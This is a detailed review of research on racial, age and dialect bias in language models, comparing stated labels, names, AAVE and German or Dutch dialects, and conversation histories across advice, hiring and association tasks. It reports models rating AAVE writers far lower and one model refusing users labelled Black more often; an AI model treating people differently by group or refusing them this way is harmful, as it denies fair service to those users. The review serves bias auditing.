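An auditor would find almost no bias in these models by putting names in the system prompt, but would find it almost everywhere by putting labels in the user prompt. The sizes of the gaps differ just as much. In the table below, a positive number means a higher average for the group named first, and an asterisk marks a significant gap. The first four rows are in percentage points.

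| Task and groups | Label, user prompt | Label, system prompt | Human history | Synthetic history | Name, user prompt | Name, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral verdicts, Black minus White | −4.0* | −1.1* | +1.2* | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Medical advice, Black minus White | +8.9* | +5.3* | +1.3* | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Medical advice, 55+ minus 18–34 | +13.1* | +10.5* | +0.3 | −1.6* | +0.2 | +0.8 |
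| Benefits, Hispanic minus Asian | −0.3 | +0.1 | −1.5* | +1.9* | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Issue writing (1–5), Black minus White | +0.104* | +0.044* | −0.013 | −0.009 | +0.008 | +0.007 |
| Salary, 55+ minus 18–34 | +$7,849* | +$5,286* | −$177 | +$276 | +$58 | +$78 |

On every task, the largest gap between any two groups came from a label in the user prompt. Names produced no gap above 1.2 points on any task scored in percentages.

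A cue can also change the models' answers a great deal while affecting different groups similarly. Names in the user prompt and synthetic histories moved answers furthest from the no-cue baseline, but they produced few disparities. Adding any cue lowered the models' agreement with Reddit on the moral verdicts, by up to seven points.

Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that giving different groups different advice may sometimes be sound. They argue that this does not affect their conclusion, because a justified difference should appear whichever cue signals the group. That holds only if the model can infer the group equally well from each cue. A first name is weak evidence of a person's age, so a model that gives older patients more cautious advice could reasonably do so after "I am 60 years old" but not after a first name.

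### The reversals

Weeber and colleagues cite two tasks, the moral verdicts and the issue writing, where labels and conversation histories have opposite effects for race. On the moral verdicts, the models agreed with Reddit 4 points less often for users labelled Black in the user prompt than for users labelled White. With human conversation histories, they agreed 1.2 points more often for Black users. Both gaps are statistically significant, but they don't show which group the models judged more harshly, because a verdict that differs from Reddit's can be too severe or too lenient.

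The evidence for a reversal in the issue writing is weaker. Labels made the texts written for Black users slightly less favourable to the issue, by 0.104 on the five-point scale. Human histories made them more favourable by 0.013, which is not significantly different from zero.

The appendix shows other reversals among the 96 comparisons it lists, each between two groups on one task. In 29 comparisons, at least two cues produced a significant gap, and in 10 of those, two significant gaps had opposite signs. In nine of the ten, the opposite gaps came from a label and a conversation history. The tenth is the benefits row in the table, where human and synthetic histories produced opposite gaps between Hispanic and Asian users, although the two kinds of history were among the most highly correlated cues in the study.

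In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, a proposal for auditing how models treat their users, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue that such inconsistency is to be expected because cues differ in how explicit and informative they are. They expect explicit statements to have stronger and more consistent effects. This fits the large difference between labels and names, but it doesn't explain the reversals, since a weaker signal of the same group should produce a smaller disparity in the same direction. Either the histories convey something besides group membership, such as their topic, or some of the reversals are due to chance.

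### Significant results and effect sizes

Gaps of the same size can differ in statistical significance, so counting significant results is different from comparing effect sizes. With human histories, the gap between Black and White users was 1.3 points on both medical and benefits questions, but only the medical gap was significant, so the benefits gap is counted as no disparity. The number of questions also affects which gaps are significant. There were 500 questions for the moral verdicts and about 100 for each of the five advice areas, which allowed a smaller gap to reach significance on the moral verdicts.

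The difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may be only noise. In a blog post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of two identical experiments with *p*-values of 0.2 and 0.005. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Most researchers would ignore the first result and treat the second as strong evidence, but the two estimates are only about 1.1 standard errors apart, a difference that often arises by chance.

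In the study, human histories produced a significant disparity in 9 of the 24 combinations. Only 2 of those 9 showed exactly the same set of significant differences under any other cue. One was on benefits questions, where human histories and system-prompt labels both produced a significant gap only between men and non-binary users. The other was on medical questions, where human histories and system-prompt names both produced a significant gap only between the two younger age bands.

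An exact match is a demanding standard, because one extra significant gap counts as a mismatch. For race on the medical questions, human histories gave three significant gaps: White users were told to seek care less often than Black, Hispanic or Asian users. Labels in the system prompt gave the same three gaps in the same direction, plus one between Asian and Black users. The gap between Black and White users also differed in size, at 5.3 points with the labels and 1.3 with the histories.

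### System prompt or user prompt

Moving a label from the system prompt to the user prompt made the disparities larger. On the moral verdicts, for example, the accuracy gap between male and non-binary users grew from 2.8 to 7.1 points. Weeber and colleagues attribute the increase to the user prompt's later position in the conversation. They also suggest that a model may treat a user's own mention of race or gender as a request to tailor the answer.

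Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, had found the opposite. They told six commercial models which of 50 demographic groups the user belonged to and asked them to describe each group in turn. They then measured how much the negativity of each group's description varied with the user's identity. It generally varied more when the identity was in the system prompt than in the user prompt, most of all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a second experiment, the models ranked cases competing for a resource such as an organ transplant. In five of the six models, putting the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than putting it in the user prompt.

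But the user prompt contained only a statement such as "I am Black", while the system prompt identified the user and also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". Given this instruction and a Black user, Gemini 1.5 Pro explained its ranking of transplant patients in an imitation of Black vernacular speech. It answered in formal English when the same identity was stated in the user prompt. The instruction could therefore explain much of the effect that Neumann and colleagues attribute to position.

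The two studies also measured different outcomes on mostly different models. The only model they both tested was GPT-4o mini, for which Neumann and colleagues found that position had practically no effect on the descriptions.

Weeber and colleagues' prompts are the better test of position because they contain no such instruction in either place. But most of their wordings also change with the position, for example from "The user is Black" to "I am Black". Only "You are talking to a Black person" appears in both places. Comparing the results for that sentence alone would isolate the effect of position, but the published figures average over all five wordings.

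### The case for human conversation histories

Weeber and colleagues consider human conversation histories their most realistic cue because real people wrote them and because users may rarely state their race or gender when asking for advice. They warn that audits based on explicit labels may overestimate how much models tailor their answers to a user's group. They advise researchers to base claims about bias on several cues rather than on histories alone.

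Explicit labels may be less artificial than this suggests. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that assistants increasingly retain names, stated facts and past conversations. If a user mentions being Black once, that fact may be included in the model's input in many later conversations.

The PRISM histories are also only partly natural. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that the participants were hired through data-labelling platforms and may not have used the models as they would in daily life. Only 3,113 of the 8,011 conversations were unguided. In the rest, PRISM's creators had asked participants to discuss their values or a controversial topic. Weeber and colleagues then added test questions that the participants had never asked.

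A more serious problem is that each persona had only five human conversations, and Weeber and colleagues did not control their topics. The significance tests still treat a persona's answers, about 10,500 per cue in each advice area, as independent.

Suppose the share of "yes" answers has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across conversations. With five conversations per group, the margin of error on the gap between two groups would be about 6 points, no matter how many questions were asked after each conversation. The gaps of 1.2 and 1.3 points between Black and White users could easily come from the choice of conversations. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 190 conversations per group.

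All ten reversals in the appendix have a conversation history on at least one side, so this doubt applies to all of them. Without the histories, only one reversal would remain, between labels and names on the moral verdicts, and both of its gaps are below 1 point. The large gaps under labels are more reliable because every group received the same five wordings.

In Neplenbroek and colleagues' much larger set of conversations, the significant gaps on yes-or-no questions averaged between 0.66 points (legal) and 2.22 points (benefits), even for the two most distinct groups. A study with five conversations per group could not reliably detect gaps that small or determine their direction.

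## Hireability ratings that rise with Black names and fall with Black dialect

In most of the reversals in the advice studies, at least one cue produced a gap of no more than a point or two. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports a much wider reversal. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but rated people who wrote in AAVE as less hireable than people who wrote in SAE, by an average of 30.5 points.

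Törnberg studied annotation, in which researchers or companies have a model label large numbers of texts, for example as toxic or angry. The cue therefore describes the person the model is assessing, not the user. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg ran models from nine organizations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

### The two experiments

The names experiment used 211 short biographies and changed only the name. Törnberg took candidate names from voter registration data and used a model that turns text into numerical vectors to choose 40 for each of five groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. The Black names were those whose vectors were closest to phrases such as "Black American community" and furthest from phrases for the other groups. They include Tyrone and Shaniqua, but also Bessie and Luther.

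The models answered yes or no to 39 questions about the person, such as whether they were hireable, intelligent or lazy, producing 4,009,521 answers in total. Törnberg says the biographies are 80 to 200 words long, but the published example is a greeting followed by "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." It mentions no job or qualifications, so a model has little besides the name to base a hiring judgement on.

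For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions, with the same content as some of the biographies, and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation. Each text had an SAE version and an AAVE version, which Törnberg made by applying nine documented features wherever the grammar allowed, such as leaving out "is", using "be" for recurring states and replacing "-ing" with "-in'". The models answered 14 of the 39 questions for the introductions but judged the messages only for anger and toxicity, so the hireability result comes from just the 15 introductions. The experiment produced 144,402 answers in total.

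### Hireability compared with other ratings

The table shows five ratings for which Törnberg reports an average gap in both experiments. Gaps are in percentage points of "yes" answers, and "same sign" is the number of models, out of 19, whose gap was in the same direction as the average.

| Rating | Black minus White names | Same sign | Significant | AAVE minus SAE | Same sign | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
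| Hireable | +3.1 | 19 | 0 | −30.5 | 19 | 14 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 | 7 | −14.8 | 16 | 9 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | 15 | 1 | −68.8 | 19 | 19 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | 15 | 1 | −77.4 | 19 | 19 |
| Poor | +0.5 | 12 | 1 | +7.8 | 16 | not given |

Hireability is the only one of the five outcomes on which names and dialect disagree in direction. On self-discipline, for example, both cues put Black people at a disadvantage, so the reversal depends on the outcome as well as the cue. The two cues also agree in direction on professional tone, but one gap is 0.9 points, which is barely distinguishable from parity, and the other is 77.4 points, which is close to the largest possible.

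Names also had mixed effects within the same experiment, so the results don't show that these models simply favour or disfavour Black names. Eighteen models rated people with Black names as more aggressive and less warm, while 16 rated them as more sociable and 17 as more nurturing.

None of the 19 hireability gaps for Black names is individually significant. Each gap is based on roughly 750 pairs of Black-named and White-named biographies, if Törnberg divided the pairs evenly among the four minority groups. Törnberg corrected for multiple testing across all 2,964 combinations of model, rating and group. Given the number of significant results, a gap needed a *p*-value below about 0.002, which means lying at least 3.1 standard errors from zero. If a model changed its answer in one pair out of ten, only a gap above about 3.6 points would be significant.

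Törnberg used a less strict significance test for dialect, correcting across only the 16 ratings for each model, and on average a *p*-value below about 0.02 was enough. Comparing 14 significant results for dialect with none for names therefore exaggerates the contrast, although the dialect gap is still about ten times as large as the name gap.

All 19 models agree on the direction of the name effect, and this agreement is better evidence for the effect than the individual tests. If each model's direction were an independent coin toss, all 19 would agree about once in 260,000 tries. But the models are not independent, because eight come from OpenAI and all 19 rated the same biographies with the same names. Their agreement is good evidence that these names raise hireability ratings in these biographies, but weaker evidence about Black names in general. Likewise, the 19 models' lower ratings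 of the same 15 introductions are not 19 separate tests of AAVE.

### The overcorrection explanation

Törnberg suggests that the positive name gap comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. An auditor can easily spot a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" on identical text, but a penalty on dialect is harder to identify. Training may therefore have overcorrected the most visible form of hiring bias and left less visible forms in place. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* raises the same possibility for models that rated women and people of colour above White men. This explanation also fits earlier work on dialect prejudice, which Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* summarises as a decline in overt racism and a rise in covert racism.

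Törnberg's data can't test this explanation, because all 19 models had already been through such training. The results for other groups fit it only partly. The best-known audits compare Black names with White ones, so a correction aimed at those audits should help Black names most. But Arab names had the largest hireability gap, at +7.6 points and significant in 12 models. Asian names gained 3.0 points, about as much as Black names, and Hispanic names showed no gap (−0.1). A general correction for minority names would not explain the Hispanic result either, unless the models failed to associate those names with a minority group.

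Changes between model generations fit the tuning explanation better, since the advantage for White names in the name-only audit by Gao and colleagues disappeared or reversed after the 2023 model. But models released in different years differ in much more than their tuning.

A stronger test compares the same model before and after tuning. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, did this with ten matched pairs of untuned and tuned models. The models chose between two résumés that stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status. Before tuning, Black candidates had about 2% better odds of selection than equally qualified White candidates (0.019 in log odds). Tuning added 0.077 in log odds, raising the advantage to about 10%.

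If tuning had overcorrected these models, they should have favoured White candidates beforehand, but they did not. Wang and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that tuning amplified the models' response to everything on the résumé. The untuned models chose almost at random. After tuning, the weights on education, experience, grades and skills were between 3.4 and 4.5 times their original size, and the advantage for Black candidates was 5.1 times its original size.

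Amplification could account for about 0.074 of the 0.096 Black advantage that Wang and colleagues found after tuning, according to a rough calculation that is not in the paper. The qualification weights grew to an average of 3.9 times their original size, and multiplying the original Black advantage by 3.9 gives 0.074. The remaining 0.022 could be a deliberate or accidental push in favour of Black candidates, but it is within the margin of error.

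Other evidence in the same study leaves open the possibility that tuning corrects an earlier bias. Wang and colleagues examined the safety portion of the tuning data for Olmo 3, a model with fully public training data. Conversations advocating equal standing were 40% less common for disability than for race, and tuning increased both the penalty on disabled candidates and the advantage of Black ones. This fits the idea that the content of the training data determines which groups benefit, though a comparison of three groups cannot establish it. Wang and colleagues also signalled race through labels, so untuned models might still favour White candidates when only a name signals race.

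### Does tuning leave dialect bias alone?

The overcorrection explanation also requires tuning to have little effect on dialect bias. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on human preferences between pairs of answers. They measured how strongly each model associated personality traits with AAVE text and with stated race labels, and concluded that the associations with dialect were harder to change than those with race labels.

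Their results support this only in some of the training runs. In the basic Llama run, the average association shifted by 0.365 for labels and 0.175 for dialect, measured as a log ratio of probabilities. When they first trained Llama on example answers, a common step in building an assistant, the shifts were 0.032 for labels and 0.053 for dialect. Neither run included names or hiring decisions, and the training data was not designed to reduce racial bias.

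Tuning may even add to the dialect penalty. During tuning, developers often score a language model's answers with a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on answers in SAE and on versions that rule-based software had translated into AAVE. All 17 scored the AAVE versions lower on average. A language model trained on those scores could learn to avoid AAVE in its own answers, and perhaps to rate it lower in other people's writing.

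Running Törnberg's texts on matched pairs of models would help separate these explanations, because they predict different changes:

| Explanation | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Overcorrection | Models favour White names and penalise AAVE | Models favour Black names, and the AAVE penalty barely changes |
| Amplification | Models slightly favour Black names and slightly penalise AAVE | Both gaps grow, along with the effect of qualifications |
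| Penalty learned from preferences | Models penalise AAVE little or not at all | The AAVE penalty appears or grows, whatever happens to names |

If tuning overcorrected for hiring bias in particular, the name gap on hireability should also change sign between untuned and tuned models, while the gap on self-discipline should stay roughly the same. Because untuned models answer such questions almost at random, testing this would require comparing their probabilities of "yes" and "no" or using very large samples.

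### Race or register

The dialect gap may also be partly due to informality, since a model might rate any informal text lower. Several of the nine features, including "ain't", "-in'" and "real" in place of "very", are also common in the informal speech of White Americans. Törnberg argues that there is no linguistic basis for rating AAVE as less professional because it follows consistent grammatical rules, but professional tone is a matter of social convention.

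The gaps fit this reading, since they are largest for questions about the language itself (77.4 points for professional tone) and much smaller for questions about the person, such as self-discipline (14.8 points) or having attended university (6.1 points). *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when three models rated 2,019 tweets in both dialects. AAVE most affected ratings of articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and barely affected ratings of determination.

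Törnberg did not measure how often the models inferred the writer's race. If they did so as rarely as the models in Tonneau and colleagues' study, they must have penalised most of the texts even though they would not have identified the writer's race when prompted.

But register is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Llama 4 Maverick associated 22% of the AAVE introductions with prison and 27% with drug use, compared with 0% and 0.4% of the SAE versions. Informality does not suggest a criminal record, so a stereotype about race or class is more plausible. The same model rated none of the AAVE introductions professional in tone but still rated 54% of them hireable, compared with 81% of the SAE versions, so its hireability ratings did not simply repeat its tone ratings.

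Presenting the texts in batches may also have enlarged the dialect gap. Törnberg used batches of ten, with each text equally likely to be in AAVE or SAE, so almost every batch contained both. Kondapally and colleagues found that rating matched tweets side by side usually produced larger dialect gaps than rating them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, which Törnberg also tested, the standardised gap grew by an average of 52%, but for some other versions of Llama it shrank. The effect may be weaker in Törnberg's experiment because the two versions of a text rarely appeared next to each other.

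A penalty on AAVE constructed from a list of features may not carry over to what AAVE speakers actually write. When Mire and colleagues replaced their rule-based translations with pairs written by people, only 6 of the 17 reward models significantly preferred SAE, and 9 significantly preferred AAVE. However, the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no question before them, so the method of translation was not the only difference.

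Törnberg recorded which features each text contains, so a further analysis could check whether the penalty depends on the most distinctive ones, such as the habitual "be", or on those common in other informal speech. But with 15 introductions, the effects of separate features would be hard to estimate. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) similarly analyzed which features affect six models' preference for continuing AAVE text in SAE, and found that syntactic features had the strongest effect.

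### Crossing names with dialect

The two experiments differ in the number of texts, the size of the batches and the statistical correction, as well as in the cue. A better comparison would use both cues on the same texts. Each introduction would appear in SAE and AAVE, and each version would carry a Black name in one copy and a White name in another. If *h* is the share of "yes" answers on hireability, the design measures how the effect of the name changes with the dialect:

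interaction = [*h*(Black name, AAVE) − *h*(White name, AAVE)] − [*h*(Black name, SAE) − *h*(White name, SAE)]

An interaction of zero means the two effects add up. With Törnberg's averages, a Black-named applicant writing in AAVE would then score 27.4 points below a White-named applicant writing in SAE, and the name advantage would offset little of the dialect penalty. A positive interaction would mean a Black name reduces the AAVE penalty, as it might if the name triggers a trained correction that also covers the applicant's writing. A negative interaction would mean AAVE lowers scores more for Black-named applicants than for White-named ones, perhaps because a White name makes the model less likely to read the dialect as a sign of race.

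Even if the penalty were the same under both names, the cause would be unclear. The model might rate all informal writing lower, or AAVE might lead it to treat the writer as Black whatever the name. A third version of each text, in informal English without the distinctive features of AAVE, would help distinguish these explanations. If it lost as many points as the AAVE version, informality would be enough to explain the penalty. Any further loss under AAVE would need another explanation.

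Such a study would need many more introductions. If the interaction varied between introductions with a standard deviation of 30 points, 15 introductions would give a margin of error of about 17 points. Reducing the margin to 3.1 points, the size of the average name gap, would take about 360.

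## Stated labels against dialect: which shows more bias

Names and dialect, the two cues behind the reversal in hireability ratings, are both indirect because neither states the person's race. Many researchers expect a sharper contrast between indirect cues and stated labels, with dialect showing more bias. Most of the support comes from three studies from 2024 and 2025, while later work on German and Dutch found more bias with labels than with dialect. The researchers who expect more bias with dialect think developers have trained models not to disparage a group that the prompt names, so a test with labels finds little bias, while a test with dialect finds the bias that remains. An auditor who accepts this explanation would trust the dialect test whenever the two disagree.

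### Matched guises

Sociolinguists study prejudice with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' traits. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They placed a tweet in a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to each adjective on a list as the next word. The adjectives came from a series of surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933.

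One set of texts paired 2,019 AAVE tweets with SAE translations, and another contained 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. For the paired tweets, the association between an adjective *x* and AAVE is

*q*(*x*) = average over pairs of log [ *P*(*x* | AAVE tweet) / *P*(*x* | SAE tweet) ]

A positive score means the adjective is more probable after AAVE. To compare dialect with labels, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White" and adjusted the prompts to fit. They tested twelve models released between 2019 and 2023. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five highest-scoring adjectives under each cue.

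| Model | Stated label "Black" | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| RoBERTa | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

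The GPT-4 row shows a disparity under both cues, but in opposite directions. The label scores compare "Black" with "White", and GPT-4 associated "brilliant" more with Black people than with White people. The label therefore reversed the bias on these adjectives rather than hiding it.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to human feedback training, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers. They compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They measured stereotype strength as the average *q* for the adjectives that Americans associated with Black people in 1933, minus the average for the other adjectives. From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, stereotype strength fell from 0.135 to −0.119 with labels but did not change significantly with dialect (0.153 to 0.187).

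So the gap between the two cues grew because the label result improved. Hofmann and colleagues write that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because with nine prompts per condition the dialect figures are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 60%. Human feedback also can't fully explain the favourable label results, since RoBERTa was trained without it and its label adjectives were mostly favourable too. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that filtering openly racist text out of the training data had a similar effect.

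In the study's best-known experiments, the models received only a tweet as the defendant's statement. They convicted 68.7% of AAVE speakers and 62.1% of SAE speakers. When the prompt specified that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAVE speakers and 22.8% of SAE speakers. Because these experiments used dialect alone, they show that dialect can change a verdict, but not that a stated label would have hidden the difference.

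### An indirect question is not an indirect cue

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, mostly changed the question rather than the cue for race. They first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on standard tests. For 98% of the ambiguous questions from BBQ, for example, it correctly answered that it did not have enough information. Then they gave it sixteen words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each. In the example they print, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

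This word association test adapts the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a response key. In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people, such as a Black and a White job candidate, and then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight models and 21 stereotypes, and found significant bias on 19 of the stereotypes in each test.

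For race, the word "black" itself produced the largest association bias. African and Arab names produced less, and Asian and Hispanic names produced none. So when the question was indirect, the label produced more bias than the names did. Yet other researchers, including those who later studied German dialects, cite these results as evidence that models show less bias when a prompt states the group.

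A prompt can be explicit or implicit in two ways. It can state the group or only hint at it, and it can ask for an opinion of the group or for something that reveals one. Hofmann and colleagues varied how the prompt indicated the group, while GPT-4's contrasting results in Bai and colleagues' study come largely from differences in what the prompt asked for.

### Black as a race and black as a colour

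In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism for the contrast. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after the tuning they call alignment. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for instance, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the indirect prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself. The 9,232 prompts covered negative traits, guilt and weapons.

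| Prompt | Biased answers before alignment | Biased answers after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, "black" and "white" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Indirect, with a prefix indicating colour | not given | 93.6% |
| Indirect, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | not given | 38.5% |

The rows need different baselines. A model that rejects every explicit stereotype scores 0%, but an even-handed model scores 50% on the indirect task because it has to give the negative word to someone. The 38.5% for names is below that baseline, and its confidence interval (33.7% to 43.2%) excludes 50%. On the same task, the same model gave negative words to "black" more than half the time but to Black names less than half the time, so the measured bias changed direction and the indirect cue looks better for Black people.

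Sun and colleagues' explanation is that the aligned model processes "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so its training against racial stereotyping is not triggered. They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying its internal activity at those two words into a new prompt about whether a masked word referred to race or colour. The score was the shift towards "colour" minus the shift towards "race". Ambiguous prompts scored 0.188, almost the same as openly colour-related prompts (0.189), whereas names scored −0.345. The unaligned model scored close to zero throughout.

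They then inserted activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the model, which reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms reduced them to 42.4%.

These interventions are good evidence that how the model reads the words matters. There is weaker support for the second half of the explanation, that recognizing race triggers a trained protection. Llama 3 8B gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it had little protection to trigger. Alignment may also have strengthened the model's associations in general, as Wang and colleagues found with résumés. Measured in log odds, the association grew about fourfold as biased pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, which is similar to the growth they found in the weight given to qualifications. A general strengthening would explain the rise in biased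 pairings without any blindness to race, but it would not explain the result for names.

The mechanism depends on a word having two meanings, so it does not apply to AAVE, though a related explanation might. The models in Tonneau and colleagues' study rarely classified AAVE writers as Black, so training tied to the concept of race might not affect how a model judges those writers.

### German dialects, named and shown

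If naming a group generally suppresses bias, it should do so for other stigmatized groups. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. Each prompt introduced two writers. In the naming condition, the prompt stated that one "writes in standard German" and the other in a dialect such as Alemannic. In the usage condition, it gave a passage by each writer.

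The passages came from 350 Wikipedia articles written in dialect. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected the translations. Ten models (nine open models and GPT-5 Mini) then did two tasks based on Bai and colleagues' tests. In the association task, they assigned adjectives to the dialect writer and the standard German writer. In the decision task, they wrote profiles of the two writers and made decisions about them, such as who should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and who should visit one for farmworkers. The tasks covered six traits that Germans associate with dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated.

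Scores run from −1 to 1, where 1 means every answer fits the stereotype and 0 means no systematic preference. With ten models and six traits, each task has 60 comparisons between naming and usage. The counts here come from the percentages Bui and colleagues report.

| Task | More bias when the prompt named the dialect | More bias when it showed the dialect | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
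| Association | 31 | 13 | 16 |
| Decision | 46 | 6 | 8 |

In the decision task, stating the label clearly produced more bias than presenting text in the dialect. In the association task, it did so in only about half of all comparisons. Some scores were too close to the maximum to differ much. For example, on the association between dialect and lack of education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 with the label and 1.0 with the text.

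Labelling writers as dialect speakers and showing text in dialect mostly gave results in the same direction, so an audit using either method would have found bias against dialect speakers on most traits. The exception was friendliness, the one favourable trait, where the result changed with the task rather than with how dialect was signalled. Most of the significant results on the association task linked dialect writers with unfriendliness, but on the decision task the models followed the human stereotype and treated them as friendly.

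Bui and colleagues tested whether the models were just reacting to text that looked wrong. They randomly corrupted about half the words in standard German text and found that the models showed more bias against dialect than against the corrupted text on every trait except friendliness.

One part of the design makes the label more likely to show greater bias. An encyclopedia passage contains clues about its writer besides dialect, and few people would expect one from someone uneducated or careless, whereas the naming prompt gives the model only the words "standard" and "dialect". A shorter, more casual text might have produced as much bias as the label, or more.

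### Adding labels to Straattaal

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in Dutch. Straattaal ("street language") is an urban variety that mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, assigned each word in a list of Straattaal and Standard Dutch words to one of two names, such as Mohamed or Thomas.

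All seven models associated Straattaal with the names that suggest a migration background. Average scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude, on the same scale from −1 to 1. Some prompts also stated which language varieties the words came from and which ethnic backgrounds the names represented. Stating this raised the score by 0.36 (*p* < 0.001), or 18 more stereotypical assignments per hundred words.

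The labels were added to the words and names rather than replacing them, so the result doesn't show which cue produces more bias on its own. The labels may have worked partly by explaining the task. A prompt stating that half the words are Straattaal and that one name belongs to someone with a migration background indicates how the experimenter expects the model to sort them. Oldenhof and colleagues also changed both labels at once, so we can't tell whether the name of the variety or the ethnic category caused the effect.

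Forty Dutch speakers did a shortened form of the same task, and the estimated effect of the labels was 0.00 (standard error 0.08). But the participants averaged 0.84 across the two versions, which left room for a difference of at most 0.32. They could not have shown an increase as large as the models' even if the labels had affected them in the same way.

In 100 of 160 completed tests, human participants sorted every word according to the stereotype, which looks more like a deliberate strategy than an automatic association. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the task is an indirect measure but not necessarily an implicit one. For the models, scores on the unlabelled task correlated at 0.58 with direct ratings of how strongly each variety suggests a migration background. If models were concealing this association when asked openly, the correlation would probably be weaker.

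### Race labels can widen a gap too

In Weeber and colleagues' study of advice, race labels in the user's message produced significant gaps on many questions where names produced almost none. Results like this don't fit the pattern that the German and Dutch results might suggest, in which labels suppress bias about race but expose bias about language.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared race labels with dialect for Black, White and Singaporean users. Each group was tested with both kinds of cue in a factorial design. The prompt either stated the user's identity or worded the instruction in the matching variety of English, while the sentence to complete stayed the same. One of the two models declined more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were White. This gap almost disappeared when the instruction was in AAVE instead.

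An audit of that model would find a racial disparity in refusals if it used labels, but almost none if it used AAVE. The evidence is narrow because the other model never declined, a single sentence represented each dialect, and nearly all the refusals were replies that failed to complete the task, such as a request for the full prompt, rather than outright refusals.

### What might reconcile the findings

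The kind of group explains some of the pattern. Bui and colleagues note that developers focus their safety work on problems such as racism and sexism and largely overlook dialect. A model might therefore have learned to avoid disparaging "Black people" but not "people who write in Bavarian". This fits the German results and the results for Hofmann and colleagues' adjectives. It does not explain why race labels widened the gaps in advice and refusals, or why mentioning a migration background did not reduce the Dutch associations.

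Differences in the outcome measured explain more. In Hofmann and colleagues' label condition, bias meant an openly negative description of Black people, which is the kind of output developers are most likely to train away. Advice and refusals contain no such description. A model that recommends a doctor's visit more often to users labelled Black disparages nobody, so training against racist language is unlikely to prevent this difference. That training might even contribute to such gaps if it leads the model to treat any mention of race with special care. Which cue shows more bias therefore depends largely on whether "bias" means worse treatment of the group or any difference in treatment. Both the label and dialect change the adjectives GPT-4 chooses, but dialect leads to more negative ones.

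The question format also affects the measured bias. Bui et al., Oldenhof et al. and Bai et al. all made the model choose between two people or groups. If only a label distinguishes two writers, the model has to use it or choose at random. Hofmann et al. showed the model one text at a time, so it could judge both speakers alike.

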